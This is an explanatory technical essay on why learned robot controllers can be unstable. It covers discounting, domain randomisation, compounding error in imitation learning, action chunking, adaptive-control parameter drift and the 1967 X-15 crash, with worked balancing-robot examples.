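With γ = 1, each step lowers V by exactly ℓ, the penalty for that step, and this decrease proves stability. With γ below 1, the next value of V is the remainder after subtracting ℓ, divided by γ, so V falls only if ℓ is greater than (1 − γ)·V. At γ = 0.2, V starts at 2.24·x² and the first penalty is 1.38·x². Dividing the remainder by 0.2 gives 4.27·x², so V nearly doubles.

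V proves the stability of a different loop, which also multiplies the state by √γ at each step. For the robot at γ = 0.2, this scaled loop has the multiplier 0.45 × 1.38 = 0.62, so it is stable even though the real robot, with a multiplier of 1.38, is not. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves, for linear systems under some assumptions, that the discounted cost is finite exactly when the scaled loop is stable.

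A finite score therefore rules out only growth faster than a factor of 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.99 that factor is about 1.005, so an error can still double every 138 steps. The optimal policy in the example is far from this limit, but a trained policy, which may not be optimal, might be close to it, and we could not tell from its score being finite.

The value function V can also rise when the loop is stable. In de Brusse and colleagues' two-dimensional example, V falls at every step only when the discount factor γ is at least 0.97, but the optimal policy keeps the loop stable for every γ above 0.12. A rising V therefore doesn't prove that the loop is unstable. Long and colleagues add correction terms to value functions so that they can be used to certify stability.

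A policy derived from a solution to Bellman's equation can be unstable. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that, for linear problems in continuous time, at most one solution gives a stable loop, and it exists only if the discounting is slow enough. The balancing robot's equation for P also has a spurious solution, a second, negative root that at γ = 0.99 gives a policy that multiplies the lean by 2.6 per step. This root can be ruled out because a sum of squares can't be negative, but an algorithm that checks only the equation could accept it.

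Training also takes time to approach the optimal policy. Policy iteration, a classical method, alternates between computing the value function of the current policy and using that function to improve the policy. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) gives conditions under which this method produces stabilising policies after enough rounds, but the result does not cover policies from training that stops earlier.

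### Averaging over randomised robots

A policy can have a sensible discount factor and still be unstable on some of the robots it was meant for. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the objective of domain randomisation as

J(θ) = average over ξ of J(θ, ξ)

where θ stands for the weights of the policy network and ξ for the randomised properties of one simulated robot and its surroundings, such as masses, friction, motor efficiency and delays. The simulator usually draws a new ξ at the start of each episode (one simulated run) and keeps it until the end. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting policies robust in the sense that they work for a whole set of environments and do not overfit to one. In control theory, robustness means that the bound holds for every ξ in the range. An average can improve while the result for some ξ gets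 much worse.

As an example, suppose one balancing robot in 10,000 has a motor twice as strong as the rest, so b = 2 for that robot and b = 1 for the others. Each episode starts from a lean of 1 and lasts ten steps, with a penalty of x² + u² per step and no discounting.

| Gain K | Cost, b = 1 | Cost, b = 2 | Average cost | Rare robot's swing per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.62 | 8.1 | 4.63 | shrinks 20% |
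| 1.5 | 4.33 | 32.5 | 4.34 | constant |
| 1.58 | 4.25 | 187 | 4.26 | grows 16% |
| 1.6 | 4.24 | 302 | 4.27 | grows 20% |

At gain 1.6 the rare robot overcorrects, as before. Its cost of 302 is about seventy times that of an ordinary robot, but it adds only 0.03 to the average because it is one robot in 10,000. Only gains between 1 and 1.5 stabilise both kinds of robot, and they all give an average cost above 4.33 because they correct the 9,999 ordinary robots a little too gently. The fixed gain with the lowest average cost is about 1.58, which is also unstable on the rare robot.

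This does not depend on extreme numbers. With the same episodes, the best gain destabilises the strong-motored robot whenever such robots make up less than about one in 350 of the total. If a simulator randomises four properties independently, all four fall in their worst tenth one time in 10,000, so a case that rare does not require an unusual fault.

With longer episodes of 100 steps, the growing lean would dominate the average in this example, and the best gain would stabilise both robots. But a real robot that keeps leaning further eventually falls, and simulations commonly end an episode once the state leaves a set range, which limits the penalty for a failure. If a fall had a fixed penalty in this example, it would have to be at least 1,000, more than 200 times the penalty for an ordinary episode, before a stable gain gave the best average.

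A designer can raise the penalty for falling, sample unusual robots more often during training, or train against the worst case instead of the average. Song and colleagues warn that such methods help only if training exposes the unstable behaviour. A policy with memory could also avoid instability by inferring b from its first step and changing its gain, which a policy with a fixed gain cannot do.

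### The peg that oscillated and drifted

Song and colleagues looked for this kind of instability in a policy they had trained. In their simulation, a stiff, fast robot moves a peg to a given position on a surface and presses with a given force. The target, the shape of the surface and its stiffness change between episodes, with the stiffness ranging from 1 to 31. A simple feedback controller with a suitable gain can do this task without final error, oscillation or drift.

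They trained a neural network on this task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and took precautions against both problems. The reward penalised abrupt changes of command, to discourage oscillation. To discourage drift, episodes lasted 8 seconds, although the peg can get close to its target in under 2. The network also received the accumulated error as an input, because a control loop with this input can come to rest only where the error is zero. Adding that input alone improved the return (the total reward of an episode) from about −1,000 to −100.

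After every 1,000 training episodes from 4,000 to 9,000, the researchers ran 8,000 tests of 16 seconds each and counted those that ended with a large error. Most of these were oscillating, and a fair number were drifting. The share of tests that ended with a large error increased with training but stayed below half a percent. With a stricter error threshold, it was 0.06% after 5,000 episodes, 0.14% after 6,000 and 0.85% after 9,000. The learning curve looked steady throughout, so anyone watching only the average return would have had no reason to look further.

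Drift can come from the limited length of the training episodes. In an 8-second episode, a flexible enough network can collect the reward by holding the peg near the target for the full 8 seconds, even if the closed loop would eventually settle elsewhere. The reward doesn't depend on what happens after the episode ends, so training doesn't correct drift that begins later.

For comparison, Song and colleagues trained a second policy under a stability constraint, which limits how steeply the network's command may change with the state, much as the balancing robot's gain had to stay within a range. They used contraction theory to derive the limit from a model of the task. The theory proves stability by showing that any two motions of the closed loop converge. With the constraint, no runs oscillated or drifted at any check.

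The difference was larger in conditions outside the training range. The researchers tested policies from episode 5,000, when instability was still very rare, with the robot's response times and the surface shape changed by up to 50% and the stiffness by up to 100%. Most runs of the unconstrained policy then missed the required accuracy, while the constrained policy maintained it in nearly all of the 8,000 runs. (The paper gives the exceptions as both eight runs and 0.01%, which do not agree.) The constraint also made larger networks usable. Unconstrained training collapsed with layers of 256 units, whereas constrained training succeeded with layers of 512 units in the policy network, as long as the network estimating the value function stayed small.

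The constrained policy also had a better return, about −70 compared with −100, so the unstable policy was a local optimum where training had got stuck. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can end in a partly unstable policy, whereas in the balancing example the best gain is itself unstable. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Discounting may have contributed, because the discount factor was 0.99 per 2-millisecond step, which gave a cost half a second ahead only about 8% of its full weight.

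This result comes from one simulated task with one algorithm, and Song and colleagues say it is an open question how often the problem occurs in reinforcement learning. A failure rate under half a percent is also low compared with the rates of other failures in learned robots. The rate matters more if the failures are tied to particular combinations of robot and surface, because anyone using that robot on that surface would see the oscillation repeatedly.

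### What training can preserve

A high reward does not show that a policy is stable. In their table of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", and they note that these methods need no knowledge of the dynamics and do not model estimation errors explicitly. A stability proof needs some description of how the robot moves and some estimate of how wrong that description might be, and model-free training supplies neither. The word "intrinsic" still allows for guarantees that an engineer adds from outside, as Song and colleagues did with a model.

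For linear systems, a training algorithm can preserve stability while it optimises an average. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, start from a gain that already stabilises every robot in a finite sample. At each round they compute the gain K̂ that policy iteration would choose for the sample's average cost, but move only part of the way towards it:

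K(new) = K + α·(K̂ − K)

A stable linear loop remains stable under a small enough change of gain. Because the sample is finite, some step size α is small enough to keep every system in it stable. Suppose the sample contains the balancing robots with b = 1 and b = 2, the current gain is 1.4 and the proposed gain is 1.6. The full step would destabilise the stronger robot, but any α below one half keeps the gain under 1.5 and both robots stable. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that such a step exists in every round. Under further smoothness assumptions, they show that a suitable fixed step size also lowers the average cost in every round.

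The cost is summed over an infinite horizon without discounting, so a robot that diverges has no finite cost, and its failure cannot be averaged away as it was in the ten-step episodes. The numerical test was to balance a simulated pendulum near upright, using 50 sampled versions whose mass and length each varied by up to 25%. The gains moved towards the optimum from both starting points.

The guarantee holds only if a single gain can stabilise every robot in the sample. For the balancing robot, the strongest motor must therefore be less than three times as strong as the weakest. The proof also covers only the robots in the sample. A sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 robot, and the designer would need to draw about 30,000 robots to have a 95% chance of including one. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie leave nonlinear systems to future work, so the result does not yet apply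 to a neural-network policy on a walking robot, whose equations of motion change whenever a foot touches the ground.

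## Why does accurate imitation of an expert not keep a robot on course?

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert who already keeps the robot on course, so there is no reward or discount factor to get wrong. An exact copy would be as stable as the expert, but in practice every copy contains small errors. Each error moves the robot slightly off the expert's path, to a state that the recordings of the expert may not include, where the network's next command is likely to be worse. Robotics researchers call this compounding error.

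### From 1 millimetre to 138 metres

Suppose that a policy guides a robot hand along a path and adds an error of 1 mm at each of 100 steps. The closed loop also multiplies the existing deviation e by some factor m:

e(k+1) = m·e(k) + 1 mm

If the loop shrinks deviations by 10% a step (m = 0.9), the total stays under 10 mm however long the motion lasts. If deviations neither shrink nor grow (m = 1), the total reaches 100 mm. If the loop enlarges deviations by 10% a step (m = 1.1), the formula gives about 138 metres, but the robot would have failed long before then, since the deviation passes 100 mm at the 26th step.

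The expert's loop can have m = 0.9 while the copy's has m = 1.1. This happens if the copy's command is wrong by 1 mm on the expert's path and by a further 0.2 mm for every millimetre the robot is away from it. The difference would not show up in the training error, because all the recordings come from the path itself.

A steadier expert produces recordings with less information about how to recover. Suppose that an expert with a gain of 1.6 demonstrates keeping the balancing robot upright, and nobody pushes the robot. Every recording then pairs a lean of 0 with a command of 0. Any gain fits this data perfectly, including 0.5, which makes any lean grow by 50% a step.

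### An exponential lower bound for stable robots

Better training cannot always solve this problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth copy of a smooth expert can accumulate error exponentially, even on a machine that is stable without any control.

In their setting, the learner receives n recordings of H steps each. It does not know the machine's equations of motion, and it can neither experiment on the machine nor ask the expert for more. Everything else is favourable. The motion is smooth and free of noise, and the expert always gives the same command in the same state. The machine is also stable in a strong sense, both on its own and under the expert's control. For any two starting states x(1) and x′(1) and any two sequences of commands u and u′,

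|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C·ρ^t·|x(1) − x′(1)| + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·|u(k) − u′(k)|, summed over k = 1, …, t

where ρ is below 1. The effect of any difference in the start or in a command therefore dies out exponentially. This property is called exponential incremental input-to-state stability.

The theorem covers "simple" imitators, whose command depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it. They may add random noise, provided that the noise has the same distribution in every state. Let ε be the size of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states. For every method that returns simple policies, some machine and expert in the family make the error during execution at least

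c·min{1.05^H·ε, 1/(M·L²)}

where c is a constant, L limits how steeply the imitator's command changes with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope changes. The factor 1.05^H doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 for a 100-step task. The second term caps the growth in the bound.

More demonstrations reduce ε, but slowly. In one case the theorem covers, ε falls as 1/√n, so offsetting a factor of 131 would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. Changing the training method does not avoid the bound. It holds for behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning from recorded data, and methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, as long as the method returns a simple policy and never interacts with the machine.

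### Two machines that look alike

The proof rests on a pair of machines that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, p and q, and takes two commands, u₁ and u₂. With the proof's constants, rounded, they are:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁ | −0.94p + 0.375q + u₁ |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂ | 0.5q + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.94p − 0.375q |
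| Expert's u₂ | 0.375p | 0 |

Without commands, both machines settle to zero. Each machine's expert brings p to zero in one step and halves q at every step. If all the demonstrations in this region start with p = 0, p stays at zero, and the recordings from A and B are identical. They show that u₁ should contain −0.375q, but not how u₁ should respond to p.

A smooth imitator behaves almost linearly near zero, so its response to a small p is roughly a·p for some constant a. The next p is then roughly (1.25 + a)·p on machine A and (a − 0.94)·p on machine B. Machine A is stable only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and machine B only if a is between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of a stabilises both machines.

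Doing nothing would be safe on both machines. On machine A, p would grow by 25% a step on its own, but q reacts to it and pulls it back. The expert's −0.375q cancels that reaction and replaces it with a direct correction of p. An imitator that copies the cancellation but not the correction removes the machine's natural stability.

Something still has to push p away from zero, so the proof adds a second region of states where the expert's command follows a complicated curve and brings p exactly to zero. The learner can estimate the curve only to within about ε, so it leaves p about ε away from zero, and the unstable loop amplifies that error. The learner could avoid the instability by departing from the expert's response to q, but it would then make a large imitation error, which is why the bound has a cap.

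The theorem depends on the learner not knowing the machine's equations of motion. A learner that knew them could consider only policies that stabilise the machine, and the error would not compound. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Every learner fails on some machines in the family, but the theorem does not establish how common such machines are among real robots.

### Machines that are unstable without control

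The result is stronger for machines that need control to stay stable, as a humanoid does. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the execution error can then be at least

c·min{2^H·ε, 1}

for any method that learns from the expert's demonstrations alone. The policy may be random or abrupt, and it may remember everything that has happened so far. An initial error of one in a million reaches the cap after about 20 steps.

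The proof requires a state with at least 43 dimensions for a 100-step task. This is realistic, since a humanoid with 30 joints has 60 joint angles and speeds. In one dimension, some policies can avoid the problem, such as one with memory that corrects its gain after the first step.

### Why chess moves and words are easier

Compounding error is much milder when an expert chooses from a finite list of actions, such as chess moves or words. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the error then grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. If a policy chooses wrongly at one step in 10,000, it makes no mistake in about 99% of 100-step tasks. Even if a mistake ruins every later step, the average number of ruined steps per task is at most 100 × 100/10,000 = 1.

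This argument counts the steps at which the imitator differs from the expert. A motor command is a real number, and a network almost never reproduces the expert's command exactly, so by this count it makes a mistake at nearly every step. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a smooth curve to within 1/n from n samples and still have zero probability of matching it exactly.

Some VLA models round motor commands to a finite set of tokens, the discrete units that a language model predicts. This rounding introduces an error that can also compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, in general, the total error cannot grow more slowly than the number of steps times the sum of the estimation error and the rounding error. Even unlimited data would not remove the rounding error.

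### A simulation in which doing nothing worked better

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a four-dimensional, slightly less unstable version of machine A. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. They measured the largest deviation in p, which the expert holds at zero.

Behaviour cloning performed badly. During training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its deviation in p grew, so a developer who chose the network with the lowest held-out error would have chosen one of the worst. If an imitator makes no correction in p, this version of the machine enlarges a deviation 43-fold in 32 steps.

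Diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a command over several passes, did better. Having it predict chunks of 4 or 8 commands and execute each chunk without using new measurements of the state improved the results further, and the error no longer grew exponentially. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger deviations at first. But these stayed bounded because the machine is stable by itself, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy. Sending no commands would fail at any actual task, however, and this machine was designed to be hard to imitate.

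The first lower bound does not apply to diffusion policies, because their randomness can vary with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show why this might help, using the example of a one-dimensional machine whose response to a deviation has a known strength but an unknown sign. A policy that guesses the sign again at each step is right half the time. One correct guess removes the deviation permanently, but each wrong guess more than doubles it. After ten steps the deviation survives in one run in 1,024, but in that run it is over 1,000 times its original size. If the error of each run is capped, the average error is small, but people near the robot would still need protection from the rare run in which the deviation keeps growing. It is unknown whether real diffusion policies work this way.

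### Action chunks and the machine's own stability

It is surprising that chunks help, because control engineers usually distrust commands that a robot executes without feedback. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain it by the machine's own stability. During a chunk, the learned policy does not react to the state, so it cannot amplify a deviation, and the machine's stable dynamics shrink it. If the policy triples a deviation each time it reacts to the state, and the machine shrinks deviations by 10% a step, a chunk of 11 steps is long enough to offset the tripling. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification.

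Under certain assumptions, a policy with long enough action chunks forms a stable closed loop, and its total error is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The robot has to execute these long chunks, not just predict them, before the policy takes its next observation.

The main condition is that the machine is stable without the learned policy. A robot arm can meet this condition if the policy sends target positions for the hand and a conventional fast controller tracks them. In simulated tests on a difficult tool-hanging task, executing somewhat longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such an inner controller, chunking severely hurt performance. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would stabilise some model of the machine, though not necessarily an accurate one. Zhang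 and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and suggest enforcing it during training.

In the preprint *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, independent researcher Goyal (2026) checked the main condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He altered one command by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the other commands unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the recorded states on any task and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. In the remaining states, it changed by less than a factor of two or too unevenly to classify.

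Over the first 8 steps, the deviation clearly grew in 40% to 85% of the recorded states, and then it tended to level off. Some of this early growth may reflect the time an arm takes to respond to an altered command. The levelling off is reassuring in practice, but it does not satisfy the theorem, which requires the deviation to shrink. Giving the policy a new observation at every step often ended the clear growth, but deviations that had grown during blind execution almost never shrank.

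Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the success of chunks in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, arguing that chunks mainly compensate for poor memory. Most imitation policies see only the last one or two camera frames, whereas a human demonstrator remembers what came before. If the person paused before grasping a table leg, a policy with two frames of memory cannot tell how long it has paused and may hover indefinitely. Committing to a chunk of actions carries the policy past the pause.

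To test this, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that demonstrated a table-assembly task using only the current and previous states. Policies that copied it did best when they took a new observation at every step. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignments to the program, chunks of intermediate length worked best again. Giving policies a longer memory also removed the need for long chunks, both in simulation and on two real tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with pauses, long-memory policies that executed fewer than 4 steps at a time succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

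Compounding error still mattered when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the program without pauses did best with chunks of 4 steps. With 200 or more, the effect was small. The two explanations are compatible, but given Zeng's experiments, a robot's higher success rate with chunks is not good evidence that chunks have made its closed loop stable.

### Demonstrations that include recoveries

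The other remedies change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error if the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction, the expert stabilises the machine (which may be unstable on its own), and both the expert and the copy are smooth. The recordings then show the expert correcting small deviations of every kind, so a network that fits them also learns to recover. The copy still has to be accurate, because the bound on the error includes the factor C²/(1 − ρ)². If the expert's loop shrinks deviations by 10% a step, ρ is 0.9 and 1/(1 − ρ)² is 100.

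A skilled expert rarely strays off course in every direction, but an engineer can make it do so through noise injection. The robot executes the expert's command plus a random disturbance, but the engineer records only the expert's command. On the balancing robot, the disturbances would produce leans of various sizes, each paired with the correct response of −1.6 times the lean, so a gain of 0.5 would no longer fit the data.

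Zhang and colleagues prove that disturbing the expert's commands during demonstrations, while recording the clean commands, prevents errors from growing exponentially. The proof covers machines with smooth dynamics and an expert that stabilises them, even if the machine is unstable by itself. The disturbances enter through the motors, as the policy's own errors do, so they push the robot most strongly in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. The training data should also include undisturbed runs, because disturbances can shift the average path away from the robot's normal one. In simulations of HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the clean ones made the policy perform very badly when the disturbances were large.

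Contact makes the smoothness condition hard to meet in manipulation and walking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very delicate tasks.

The best-known way to consult the expert repeatedly is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They tested it on steering in a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* In each round, a mixture of the expert and the current policy controls the machine. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture as

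π = β·π(expert) + (1 − β)·π(learner)

The expert then labels every visited state with the command it would have given, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. That data then includes the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves a theorem about a policy that stabilises a plasma, a hot ionised gas. If the policy satisfies a regularity condition and imitates the expert accurately on the states that it reaches itself, its error grows polynomially with time instead of exponentially.

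On a physical robot, DAgger requires letting an imperfect policy make mistakes, and a person may struggle to name the correct motor command for a state they didn't steer the robot into. HG-DAgger, a common variant, has a person take over when the robot goes wrong and demonstrate the recovery. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of a partly automated version in simulation, adding 40 corrections per round. The policies missed fewer insertions, but those trained on the program with hidden pauses still hovered and realigned endlessly, because the corrections contained the same pauses.

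### What this means for vision-language-action models

VLA models learn mainly from demonstrations, so compounding error is a concern for them too. But the lower bounds do not prove that any particular model is unstable. The bound for stable machines does not cover policies that execute chunks of actions or generate commands by a diffusion-like process, as many VLA models do. The bound for unstable machines may not apply if the model moves an arm whose inner controller tracks positions, or if a separate controller keeps a humanoid upright. It does not apply once developers add expert corrections or reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning can produce unstable policies for other reasons.

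The positive theorems do not certify VLA models either. They assume the policy receives the machine's full state, but a VLA model receives camera images, which may not show how heavy or slippery an object is. They also assume either smooth motion or a machine that shrinks every deviation by itself, and contact can violate both assumptions. Some bounds cap the error counted at each step, so a violent swing counts no more than a moderate one.

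Goyal's measurements include GR00T N1.5, a VLA model from NVIDIA, on four simulated kitchen tasks. When the robot executed the model's commands blindly for 24 steps, an added error clearly shrank in 1% to 5% of the tested states and clearly grew in 7% to 14%. When the policy could react at every step, an added error clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task across all the tasks with trained policies, including these four. Most errors neither grew nor shrank much, so these results do not show that GR00T is unstable. But they do show that a developer cannot assume the model's loop removes errors just because the human demonstrators corrected theirs.

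Applying the theorems would require a bound on how steeply the network's commands change with its inputs, and a rate of decay for deviations that holds throughout the robot's working range. A low training error provides neither. A larger set of demonstrations helps only if it includes the deviations the robot will have to recover from.

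## Does adapting during operation keep a robot within bounds?

Training data can never include every load, fault and gust that a robot will meet. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings to new conditions while the robot runs. If a motor weakens, the robot responds more sluggishly, and the controller raises its gain to compensate. This adds a second feedback loop around the one that controls the robot's motion, since the gain affects the motion and the motion changes the gain. The second loop can become unstable even if the robot would have been stable with a fixed gain.

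### An adaptive law and its proof

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the first adaptive controllers, which were autopilots for fast aircraft in the 1950s. A fixed gain worked only within a narrow range of speeds and altitudes, so engineers at MIT proposed changing each setting in whichever direction reduced the current error. This "MIT rule" could cause instability, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, so later researchers derived the adjustment rule from a Lyapunov function.

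Their method is easiest to follow on a machine with one state, ẋ = a·x + u, where the designer does not know a. The designer picks a reference model, ẋₘ = −c·xₘ + r, which describes how the machine should respond to a command r. The controller is u = −K·x + r. With the gain K* = a + c, the machine would behave exactly like the model. The error is e = x − xₘ, and the adaptive law is

K̇ = μ·x·e

where μ sets the speed of adaptation. The proof uses the function

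V = e² + (K − K*)²/μ

The error changes at the rate ė = −c·e − (K − K*)·x. When this goes into the rate of change of V, the two terms that contain K − K* cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −2c·e²

V never rises, so the error and the gain both stay bounded. If the command is also bounded, a further step shows that the error goes to zero. The designer doesn't need to know a for any of this. However, the gain may never reach K*. If the robot stands still at x = 0, for example, the law doesn't change K, even if K differs from K*.

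The proof needs the machine to have exactly the assumed form. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists what designers take for granted in the "ideal case" of a related family of controllers. They know the delay between command and response, an upper limit on the complexity of the equations, and the direction in which a command first pushes the machine. Suppose instead that a shove or a neglected motor lag adds a term η to the error's rate of change. Then

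V̇ = −2c·e² + 2e·η

Once the error is smaller than η/c, V can rise. No term pulls K back towards K*, so the gain can keep moving away from K* for as long as the mismatch lasts. Engineers call this parameter drift.

The balancing robot shows how little it takes. Its target is a lean of zero, so the error is the lean itself, and a step-by-step version of the law is

K(k+1) = K(k) + 0.1·x(k)²

The gain can only increase. Suppose it starts at 1.6, with b = 1 and no motor limit, and a steady wind pushes with 0.1 at every step. The lean settles near 0.17, which is harmless, but each step adds a little to the gain. After about 2,600 steps, or 52 seconds at 50 steps a second, the gain passes 3. Above 3, the robot overcorrects, and each wider swing raises the gain further.

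### The example of Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein (the Stein of *Respect the Unstable*) showed that the adaptive laws of the time could fail in this way on a very tame machine. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reran their example with a single adapting gain:

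| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Machine | ẋ = −x + 2v |
| Neglected motor lag | v̈ + 30v̇ + 229v = 229u |
| Reference model | ẋₘ = −3xₘ + 3r |
| Controller | u = −K·x + 1.5r, starting from K = 0.65 |
| Command | r = 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) |

The machine is stable without any control. The designer knows about the first line of the table but not the second, which is the lag. The lag delays slow commands by about 0.13 seconds, while the machine takes about a second to respond, so leaving out the lag looks reasonable. The ideal gain is 1, and the loop stays stable with a fixed gain of up to about 17.

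The oscillating part of the command causes the problem. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 Hz), the machine and its lag shift the output by half a cycle, so the output moves opposite to the command. Even with K at its ideal value, the average of x·e is then about 0.02 instead of zero, so the law keeps raising the gain, and nothing stops the gain before it reaches 17. Hussain and colleagues found that the output, the error and the gain all became unstable in simulation.

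The drift is slow. With the gain limited to just below 17, it took 1,377 seconds, about 23 minutes, to reach that limit. Averaging the equations over a cycle suggests that the gain would still be below 3 after ten minutes, so a ten-minute test would have shown no instability.

The command was a deliberately hard case. When it was 0.3 + 2·sin(8t) instead, the error stayed below 1 and the gain never came near the limit. But nobody can guarantee that a robot will never receive a command, or meet a vibration, near the frequency at which the lag left out of its model reverses the response.

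### The X-15 crash of 1967

Years before that analysis, an adaptive controller contributed to a fatal accident in the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. Tail surfaces have little effect in thin air but a strong effect in thick air, so the third X-15 carried an adaptive system, the MH-96, to compensate.

The X-15's MH-96 controller adapted differently from the law described above. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small. This made the aircraft respond almost uniformly in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, without requiring designers to know its aerodynamics accurately. But over 65 flights, NASA found that stray inputs could lower the gain at the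 wrong time, and that the gain sometimes rose above its critical value. The actuators and electronics then reached their limits, and the aircraft's motion diverged.

Thin air corresponds to a low b in the balancing robot. A gain of 3.2 is right for b = 0.5, since it multiplies the lean by 0.4 at each step. If b returns to 1 before the gain comes down, the multiplier becomes −1.2 and each swing is 20% larger than the last.

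On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to 266,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96, its adaptive control system, went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. NASA's biographical page *Michael J. Adams* adds that the oscillation kept the system from lowering its pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began, and Adams died.

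The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft deviate because of some combination of distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo. It also concluded that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a second review, describes the flight as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that review, attribute the start of the accident to the arcing. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the first malfunctions appeared, and they found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. They agree with the board about the last seconds. The loads from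 the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and Adams would probably have prevented the break-up by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

The adaptive controller removed what NASA calls a good chance of rolling upright and landing, though it did not start the accident. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain, but that had not been fatal on 64 earlier flights. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, told NASA (2015) that a classical pencil-and-paper approximation explains the limit cycle, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

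### Dead zones, leakage and projection

In the 1980s researchers repaired the adaptive laws, mainly by restricting when or how far the gain may move. The three best-known repairs all stop the drift in the balancing example, where the gain became unstable above 3:

| Repair | Rule added to the law | Gain under the steady wind | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Leave K alone while the lean is below 0.17 | Stays at 1.6 | The robot never adapts to errors smaller than this |
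| Leakage | Subtract 0.001·(K − 1.6) at each step | Settles near 2.25 | Pulls a correct gain back towards 1.6 too |
| Projection | Never let K exceed 2.5 | Stops at 2.5 | The designer must know that b stays below 1.2 |

Each repair gives up the guarantee that the error goes to zero. With a dead zone, the error can stay anywhere inside the zone. Leakage continually erases part of what the adaptive law has learned, which leaves a small permanent error even when there is no disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which keeps a network's weights from becoming extreme for a similar reason.

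Hussain and colleagues prove that projection, with a suitable cap on the gain, keeps everything in the loop bounded for any bounded command and any starting state. The proof assumes that the gain starts below the cap and that the neglected lag belongs to a certain class. For the Rohrs example, they chose a cap of 16.7.

A bounded output can still be unsafe. With the gain stuck at 16.7, the equations give an output that swings by about 8 in each direction, while the reference model swings by only 0.34. A robot arm in that state would be dangerous to stand next to. The cap on the gain must also be below the level at which the lag destabilises the loop, so the designer must know something about the dynamics that the model leaves out. Without such knowledge, guarantees tend to hold only for a limited region of starting states, as *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine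 Learning* (2019) notes.

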